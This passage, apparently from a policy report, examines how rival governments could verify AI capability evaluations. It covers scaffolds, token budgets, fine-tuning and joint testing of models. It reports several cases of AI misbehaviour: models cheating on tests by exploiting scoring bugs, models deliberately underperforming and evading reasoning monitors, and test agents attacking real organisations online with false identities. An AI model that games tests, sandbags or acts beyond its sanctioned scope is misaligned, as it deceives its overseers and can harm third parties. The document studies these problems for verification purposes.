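Other studies find much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for scaffolds. The scaffold mainly affected token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which five scaffolds differed by 4.9 points with the same model, while twelve models differed by 16.8 points in the same scaffold.

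Some reported effects may also be partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold changed one model's result by up to four tasks. But another model's result rose from 11 tasks to 13 when the same test was repeated with nothing changed.

The large gaps seem to arise mostly when a scaffold fails to give the model something it needs, such as its earlier reasoning. *What Does a Harness Buy?* gives another example, in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Scores may differ much less among competent scaffolds for software work. Negotiators could therefore gain a lot just by ruling out badly connected scaffolds, for instance by letting each side connect its own model to the shared software.

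It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, gives some evidence that they do. It reports scores on software tasks from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the second range mixes two models. On a harder software benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Astra is stronger than any of these models, and its score still depended heavily on the harness.

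Studies also disagree about whether model rankings hold across scaffolds. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of 66 configurations in which the order of the models reversed between scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which the order remained stable but the scores became harder to predict. Even the second result would be a problem for an agreement with a fixed threshold, because the threshold applies to scores, not rankings.

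### Open contests to raise a score

To find out whether its testers had missed something, a government could invite other teams to do better. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research tried this at two hacking competitions in March 2025. The first offered AI teams $7,500 in prizes and gave all entrants 48 hours to solve 20 challenges. Palisade chose the challenges expecting one of its own agents to solve about half of them.

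That agent solved 14. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, and the best of them ranked 20th among 403 registered teams, most of them human. The agents may have used different underlying models, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the scaffold. But an official relying only on Palisade's forecast would have greatly underestimated how well the AI entries would do.

More work did not always bring a higher score. One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17 hours, yet both solved 19 challenges. Palisade also solved 19 by giving instructions to Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product. The challenges were too easy to distinguish between these entries.

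The second competition was harder and did separate them. The team that had spent 500 hours solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's Claude Code entry solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. A rule based on hours of elicitation or a scaffold's earlier results would not have detected this mismatch.

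A contest's results depend on who takes part. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although another company volunteered. The best engineers may prefer to keep their methods private. A government that won't give outside teams its most capable model could hold the contest on an older or public model, then use the winning scaffold in its own secret tests. However, that scaffold might not suit the newer model.

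### A shared scaffold, each side's own, or both

If a treaty requires both sides to use the same scaffold, their scores are comparable, but the scaffold may suit one side's models better. Letting each side use its own best scaffold gives a more realistic score, because a rival's hackers would use the model and scaffold together. But if the scaffold is secret, the state receiving the score can't tell how much of it comes from the model.

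The governments could declare both scores. Suppose that A's model scores 63% with the shared scaffold and 99% with A's own, while B's scores 50% and 55%. (The figures are invented, although A's resemble Astra's.) A leads by 13 points on the first measure and 44 on the second. B's small improvement might mean that its model already suits the shared scaffold, that its engineers are less skilled, or that B kept its best software out of the test. Seeing both scores would at least give A a reason to ask B for an explanation.

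The agreement could use the shared scores for comparisons and base any precautions on the higher of each side's two scores. A government would then gain nothing by choosing a private scaffold worse than the shared one. It could still choose one that was only slightly better, so the shared score sets a minimum level of effort but doesn't prove that a government tried hard.

Several shared scaffolds would make the floor higher and fairer. Each side could contribute one, and a third country another. The governments could count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) illustrates the possible gain on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solved with at least one scaffold, though not necessarily the same one each time.

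A comparison between one scaffold and several would have to fix the total number of attempts. Adding scaffolds can also add attempts, and part of any apparent gain from using varied scaffolds might come from the extra attempts alone.

### How to count runs that exploit the test

An agent is sometimes scored as successful without doing the task, for example because it found the answer in a hidden file or exploited a fault in the scoring software. METR (2026) counts such a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

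In June 2026 METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its own scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon, at a 50% success rate, depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
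| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. But if an agreement required notification at 24 hours, a government that would have to notify under either of the other rules could avoid doing so by choosing the first.

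If a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a success credits it with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure can make the score too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Testers could fix the fault it exploited and repeat the run, but this would cost more, and the model might find another fault.

Cheating is harder to define in hacking tests, because finding an unexpected way into a computer is part of the skill. The rules would have to specify beforehand which machines and methods are off limits, and testers would have to tell the model. METR thinks prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a government that counts cheating as failure could lower its model's score by leaving the instructions vague.

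The simplest protection is to declare the number of honest successes, cheating runs and failures. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model succeeds honestly 40 times, cheats 30 times and fails 30 times. The score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A rival that receives all three counts can calculate each score. It still has to trust the other side to have looked for cheating, because undetected cheating is counted as honest success.

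A scaffold may also contain answers to the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that one customer-service scaffold included examples from the benchmark. They also searched the logs and identified eight cases on another benchmark in which agents had found the correct answers online.

### The hazards of live internet access

The harm an agent can do to other people's computers is a much bigger problem than its looking up answers. Testers have good reasons to allow internet access in hacking tests, since real attackers have it and agents may need to download tools. Testers also switch off the developer's filters against misuse. In July 2026 the UK institute tested with internet access on and these filters off.

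AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

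AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of an isolated environment, and it had not told them to avoid using the internet in this way. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, although some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

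Some ways of increasing testing effort could therefore make an incident more likely. A long run on a very hard task, with repeated prompts to continue, gives an agent time and reason to try something its testers did not intend. Between rivals, the consequences could be worse than a breach of a website's rules, because if an agent under test in A attacked a company in B, officials in B might take it for a deliberate attack by A.

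An effort standard could avoid much of this danger without restoring the filters by having testers copy the agreed tools and reference material onto an isolated network before the test. The score might fall somewhat, because the agent could not search for anything the testers had not provided, but both sides would work under the same restriction and could state it with their results. A list of required tools would also prevent a government from using safety as an excuse to test its model with almost none.

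AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding finer controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. Rival governments could make similar controls a condition of any test that needs a live connection.

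## Experiments on fine-tuning and withheld capabilities

A larger token budget or a better scaffold may not help if a model underperforms on purpose. A developer could train a model to do badly on tests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to how Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. An advanced model might also underperform on its own, for instance to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring.

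Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove a dangerous ability may accidentally hide it. An honest government could then declare a low score for a model that still has the ability.

Better prompts can't rule out withheld capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, even if nobody has found that prompt.

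Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is withholding capabilities either. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which advanced models covertly underperformed 16–36% of the time despite a monitor that read their reasoning. This is evidence that models can evade such a monitor, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose to.

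### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can't tell whether a test has found all of an ordinary model's ability, because they don't know its true level. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password. Because they could measure that ability by supplying the password, they knew how much each method had missed.

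Researchers often report such results as a recovery rate:

R = (S_after − S_locked) ÷ (S_open − S_locked)

S_locked is the model's score without the password, S_open is its score with the password, and S_after is its score without the password after testers have applied their method. Suppose a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it, and 74% without it after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has recovered 54 of the 60 withheld percentage points, so the recovery rate is 90%.

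The 2024 experiments used small models, now long outdated. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration (a complete worked answer) often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn much less from one letter than from a full solution. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also restored performance on others, including some that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

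*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, compared several methods of recovering hidden abilities from password-locked models and from a new kind that was harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters the signals inside a network while it runs, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities of the harder-to-unlock models.

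Fine-tuning therefore ranked first, prompting second and steering last. The prompting methods included few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples in the prompt. It costs far less than fine-tuning and needs no access to the weights, so testers have good reason to try it first. But a low score after few-shot prompting is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially in programming or hacking.

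Steering has since improved. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) edited a single internal signal in small models that underperformed on science questions. The edit recovered the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery rate of 96%. The edit failed on the harder kind of model, which required a second method that inserts a stored internal record of the password.

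These methods would be difficult to use on a rival's model, or even on one's own. Tan and colleagues found the signal by comparing each model's internal state on 40 questions in its honest and underperforming conditions. Testers who suspect a model of underperforming usually don't know how to put it into its honest condition, and if they did, they could run the whole test in that condition.

### Blind tests of detection

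In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a blind test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one set of tasks. A second team had to identify them. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune them.

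The table shows how likely the evaluators thought it was that each model was holding back.

| Model | Holding back? | Before fine-tuning was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a model that held back, or at most 50% for one that didn't. The evaluators got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. They probably overstated some of their figures, because the rules rewarded confidence. Even so, after the first phase they recommended only Cedar for release.

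The evaluators' mistake about Yew would be particularly dangerous between rivals. Yew was a copy of a small, honest model, padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was. They expected more from a model of that apparent size and found its ordinary errors suspicious. A government that overestimates its rival's developers could make the same mistake and take an honest low score for cheating.

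Prompting misled the evaluators most. Some prompts raised the scores of honest models at least as much as those of dishonest ones. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal signals, correctly pointed to Cedar. But they also gave false alarms, and the evaluators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes still perform differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

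*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging means scoring below a true ability that testers may not know. The experiment therefore checks for a general tendency to sandbag rather than for sandbagging on a particular test. Evidence of such a tendency could justify more testing, but a rival couldn't use it to work out how many points to add to the score.

Fine-tuning was much better at bringing out the hidden ability than the evaluators were at identifying the models that were hiding it. Training on one correct demonstration restored Cedar's performance across its tasks. The evaluators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but when the researchers later did, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

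An effort standard could use this difference. If A fine-tunes its model and declares the higher score, B doesn't need to know whether the earlier score was lower because the model was sandbagging or because the testers used a poor prompt. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, since it can't yet be detected reliably.

The type of fine-tuning matters, though. When the evaluators trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero but scores on most tasks got worse. A helpful-only model, which is trained this way, may therefore still score below its real ability. Training on different kinds of task from the one being tested helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did almost nothing for Oak. To guard against a model like Oak, testers would have to fine-tune on the same kind of task whose score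 they report.

These results come from one team of evaluators and ten models, five of them from an easier trial round. In that round, the evaluators identified one of two underperforming models and wrongly flagged none of the others. Both underperforming models in the main round came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself to hold back.

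### Why fine-tuning should work, and when it fails

Fine-tuning a model on a dangerous skill penalises it for holding back, if it also holds back on the tuning tasks. If the model already has the skill, the easiest way to match the good demonstrations is to stop holding back. A score that stays low on new tasks after fine-tuning is therefore evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Goemans and colleagues accept fine-tuning as evidence in their argument that a model is too weak to assist cyberattacks. In their view, a scheming model could not keep its capabilities hidden despite fine-tuning without a sudden, large jump in capability. They suggest checking for such jumps by tracking capability across a family of models. Between rivals, this would require A to declare scores for its older models too, measured by the same procedure.

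The argument depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but fell short of their own hidden ability, however many answers the researchers used. A government that wanted a low score could have mediocre hackers write its demonstrations and still truthfully report that it had fine-tuned the model.

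Good demonstrations can also fail if they don't suit the model. A human expert might find a software flaw by reading the code closely, while a model might do better by running thousands of quick experiments, so training it to copy the expert could make it worse at finding flaws. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained to reason at length may have a distinctive style, which another model's demonstrations could disrupt.

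The country with the stronger model has an extra problem, because it has no better model to supply demonstrations. In the blind test, the demonstrations came from a more capable model. A country that is behind could get them from its rival's commercial models, although the US government already accuses Chinese firms of copying American models in a similar way. The leading country would need human experts, who may be less capable than its model at some tasks.

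Poor convergence, where training stops before the model has learned from the demonstrations, is another way for the argument to fail. Testers might use too few steps or unsuitable settings. Comparing scores before and after training on both groups of tasks helps to reveal this:

- If neither score rises, the training may simply have failed, and the result says little about the model's ability.
- If the score rises only on the tuning tasks, the model may have memorised them, or it may still be holding back on the evaluation tasks.
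- If both scores rise, the training has brought out or taught something that carries over to new tasks.

For some tasks, such as planning original research, testers may have no correct answers to train the model on. They can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is trained to favor the kinds that score well. This works only if testers can score the attempts reliably and some of the attempts succeed. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 has only about a 6% chance of containing a success.

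A model could resist reinforcement learning by avoiding good answers throughout training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that did so on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored the hidden abilities, but that remedy isn't available when nobody can write the solutions.

Long agentic tasks are difficult for fine-tuning even with good examples. During training, the model continues a record of someone else's steps, whereas in the test it continues its own. A sufficiently capable model might notice the difference and hold back only in the test. If so, a rival that fine-tuned the model on short questions would learn little about whether it could carry out a hacking operation that takes hundreds of steps.

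### An example of a fine-tuning budget

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) gives some indication of what a serious effort involves. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, a model now more than a year old, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

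The researchers started from a near-final version of the model. They made a separate helpful-only version with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without harming general ability. For biology, they trained the near-final version to stop refusing, use a web browser and solve problems from public, internal and artificially generated datasets, all at the same time. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges.

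Fine-tuning raised scores much more in biology than in hacking. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. On professional-level hacking challenges, the gain was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and training the model to use the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them.

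They also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, repeated attempts, and a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several next steps. None would have brought gpt-oss up to the level of OpenAI's o3, the model they used for comparison. But they list reasons their result might still be too low, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and a lack of examples of newly discovered flaws in real software.

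The table compares what three of the studies disclosed.

| | Greenblatt and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training material | One to several hundred demonstrations | One demonstration per task type used, up to 16 allowed | 264 hacking challenges, plus several biology datasets |
| Source | Strong model or reference answers, with a weaker model for comparison | Stronger model | Public, internal and artificially generated data |
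| Main method | Supervised fine-tuning, with some reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| Resources | Many passes over each demonstration | 80 person-hours for the phase with training | Attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget assumed |
| Starting point | Locked model | Suspect model | Near-final version |
| Refusal training | Not the subject of the study | Removing it did not raise scores | Removed during the biology training, and in a separate helpful-only version |

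### What the two governments would have to specify

A dollar amount would leave most of these choices open. Seven figures can mean $1 million or nearly $10 million, and either sum could pay for one well-planned training run or several bad ones. The governments would need to agree on a list of training settings as well as an amount.

The number of demonstrations should depend on the task, since one was often enough for programming but several hundred were necessary for multiple-choice questions. Testers could report the score after training on 1, 2, 4, 8 and more demonstrations, up to an agreed maximum. If the score is still rising at the maximum, the other side can see that more demonstrations would probably have raised it further. A separate rule should cover the quality of the demonstrations. For example, it could require each demonstration to pass an automatic check and its author to score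 above an agreed level on similar tasks.

The agreement should count computation for the main training run separately from computation for the trial runs that testers use to choose settings. Otherwise, a government could use its whole allowance on one run with unsuitable settings. Arithmetic operations would be a fairer unit than dollars, for the reasons given earlier about inference compute. The declaration could also state the number of training steps.

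A rule on method could require supervised fine-tuning wherever good demonstrations exist, followed by reinforcement learning wherever testers can grade the results. Each side would then declare the higher score. Using both methods would take more effort than using one, but one may draw out a withheld capability when the other fails.

The starting checkpoint is the saved version of the model from which fine-tuning starts. A government could lower its score by choosing an early, weaker checkpoint. The rule should therefore name the version that the developer plans to use or release, and require a new test if the developer later trains it further. Wallace and colleagues note that the results for their near-final version aren't exactly comparable with those for the released model, though the two had similar capabilities.

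The agreement should require testers to remove refusals before they train the model on the dangerous task, and to report the score after each step. Removing refusals may account for much of the gain in biology but add nothing in hacking. It would not show in either field that the model is no longer withholding capabilities.

### When fine-tuning teaches the test

Fine-tuning can also make a score too high. In the blind test, one task was to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a program that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on one successful game, most models scored close to 100% because they could repeat the moves from that game without having learned to play well.

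Oak is a less obvious case. Its password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35, a recovery rate of roughly 270%. Fine-tuning also improved honest models such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on difficult science questions. A rival that treated every gain from fine-tuning as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly accused Baobab and overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

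Testers can also inflate the score by choosing among versions. The evaluators in the blind test saved the model at several stages of training and kept whichever did best on the evaluation. Suppose ten saved versions all have a true success rate of 20%, and testers measure each on 100 tasks. Each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 6 points too high on average. The real effect would be smaller because successive versions resemble each other and face the same tasks.

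Dividing the test items as described earlier guards against both problems, provided testers also choose the final version without looking at the evaluation set. Wallace and colleagues trained on the easier and uncategorised hacking challenges, used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final score. They also removed overlapping challenges from the benchmark and blocked websites that contained solutions.

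Held-out tasks must also differ enough from the tuning tasks. If two hacking exercises contain the same flaw under different names, a model that has memorised one will solve the other. The governments could group exercises by type of flaw and put each group entirely in either the tuning set or the held-out set. But as Oak showed, a model may hold back selectively, so fine-tuning on one type of task may fail to unlock another. The governments could therefore include some held-out tasks similar to the tuning tasks and others based on flaws that the tuning tasks don't contain, and declare the two scores separately.

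Even a perfect separation can't show whether fine-tuning revealed an old skill or taught a new one. How much this matters depends on what the score is for. If B wants to know what A's intelligence services could do with the model, a skill they could teach it in a week is almost as worrying as one it already has. But to tell whether the model deceived its testers, B must know which of the two happened.

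Evaluators could compare a suspect model's gain from fine-tuning with the gain of a model they know is not withholding capabilities. In the blind test, fine-tuning one such small model on a single demonstration raised its score on some reasoning tasks by 10 points. If the same training raised a suspect model's score by 30 points, the extra 20 would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of withholding, because models learn at different rates.

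Governments could compare their fine-tuning procedures on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss without sharing secret weights. If state A's procedure added 12 points on hidden tasks and state B's added 3, A would have grounds to ask for a stronger effort on B's own model. The comparison would show what B's testers can do, but B could still secretly use a weaker procedure on its own model to produce the declared score.

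## Government practice: joint tests among allies and tests of a rival's models

Several governments have tested models jointly, but only with their allies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes behind the *Best Practice* document, held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and published a third in July 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. American and British institutes have tested Chinese models on their own, mostly models whose weights anyone can download.

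### Joint tests among allies

The February 2025 exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders, and institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as other participants. The exercise measured whether models behave safely rather than how capable they are, so it provides little evidence about elicitation.

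The third exercise tested agents in two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the part on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The same nine members took part. The main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025), so no participant had much to gain from a high or low score.

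Three members ran the hacking tests: the UK institute, the European Union's AI Office and Australia. They tested two open-weight models, which the paper calls E and F, on two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level exercises, and InterCode has 79 easier ones. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a command line, a Python tool and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token). They then changed one setting at a time.

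| Change from the baseline | Effect |
|---|---|
| Limit of 5 million tokens | Almost no additional successes |
| Temperature varied from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% from the lowest setting to the highest; Model F's changed little |
| Prompts asking for more explicit reasoning | InterCode scores fell by up to 5.5 points for E and 5.7 for F |
| No Python tool | Success fell slightly, but token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F |

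In a combined statistical analysis, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. With the baseline prompt, for example, Model E solved about 68% of InterCode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks.

The temperature result shows a weakness of the identical-inputs rule. Both models ran at the same temperature, but only Model F's configuration also restricted it to the likelier tokens. Seah and colleagues think this may be why F was less sensitive than Model E. A treaty that fixed the temperature but not the related settings would still allow the two models different amounts of randomness. The paper's closing summary also mixes up the models and says that F's accuracy fell. If a government made the same mistake in a declaration, its rival could easily take it for deception.

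The extra tokens didn't help because the models used them badly. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, often while repeating a plan that had already failed. Both models passed the point of diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. They were weaker than the models that later kept improving up to 50 million tokens.

The scaffold also contained a tool that let the agent give up. Under the baseline prompt, Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, and Model E fewer than 10%. A tester who removed that tool, or told the agent to carry on, would have demanded more effort from F with the same token limit. A government that wanted a low score could make it easy to give up.

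Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One InterCode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the test computer couldn't download a file that was available online, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40% of Model F's failures on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. All the institutes had the same faulty tasks, so they could have agreed perfectly on a score that was too low.

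The paper groups its main hacking results by model and setting, not by institute, so they show how much a setting affects the score but not whether two institutes using identical settings would get the same score.

The other part of the exercise suggests that graders can score the same work differently. Singapore ran the tests, and the institutes graded the records of what the agents did. The paper's Canadian appendix gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and its French appendix gives 60%, a difference of four or five tasks out of 156. This may be because some graders forced a verdict on unclear cases while others marked them as not applicable. AI graders did worse, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Rivals could avoid most of these disagreements in hacking tests that software marks automatically, but for other tasks they would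 need an agreed way to settle disputes.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American institute, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found them behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 much earlier, within a week of the model's release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

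In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, Kimi solved 40.0% of tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. On CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5% and gpt-oss 42.2%, so which of the two looked more dangerous depended on the test.

CAISI reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. CAISI attributes the difference mainly to the choice of tests. V4 did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and worse on some it had not, including two with unpublished tasks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of difficult science questions.

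Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from another Chinese company. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

### The British comparison and a joint test

UK AISI tested two of the same models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag of leading open-weight models behind the best closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

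The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

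The two governments then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, a week after its release and before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed all the steps in one of ten runs.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a web browser component into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% and the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes did not name those American models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report six days earlier gave 21.4%, and it doesn't explain the difference. A gap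 of 2.6 points hardly matters when the leaders are at 76%, but it could matter a great deal for a model near a treaty threshold.

| | CAISI on V4 Pro | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI on both models | UK AISI and CAISI on K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One simple agent for all models | The same agent, with a version adapted to ExploitBench | Not described | Not described |
| Budget per attempt | 0.5 or 1 million weighted tokens | The same; 300 messages on ExploitBench | 2.5 million tokens for short tasks, 100 million for networks | 100 million tokens for the network |
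| Hosting | CAISI's own deployment | CAISI's own deployment | Not the developers' services | Set-up limited the choice of tests |
| Adjustment to the model | Developer's recommended settings | Recommended settings and a maths prompt | Repeated attempts after refusals | None described |

None of the four describes any fine-tuning.

### Whether equal settings meant equal effort

CAISI says it controlled scaffolds and token budgets to make its results comparable, which is close to the identical-inputs rule. Its simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, comes from Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. When METR tested DeepSeek's R1, it instead modified the scaffold to give the agent the best chance of succeeding at its tasks (*DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, 2025).

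CAISI ran each Chinese model with its developer's recommended temperature, system prompt and reasoning settings. For the mathematics tests, it also added a short prompt from Z.ai specifying how GLM-5.2 should lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on any of the three tests. CAISI doesn't describe a similar search for better prompts in its hacking tests, where the agent has far more ways to go wrong.

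The way a tester hosts a model can also lower its score. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version, which stores each weight with fewer bits, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two sets of written questions. Rivals could use the same check, since a tester who can't match the developer's published result has probably set the model up badly. But a match on written questions doesn't show that the scaffold suits the model in a long hacking task. CAISI notes that it tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a common software benchmark, and thinks the likely reasons are differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

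Its token budgets are hard to compare with British ones. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives 300,000 tokens of new text, and reads 20 million in total because it goes back over its notes at every step. The weighted total is

200,000 + 0.23 × 300,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 669,000.

That fits within CAISI's budget of 1 million. If testers count every token the model reads and writes, the same run uses 20.2 million, eight times the UK institute's limit for short tasks. CAISI's method gives the most weight to tokens the model writes, so a model that reasons at length will reach the budget sooner than one that writes less.

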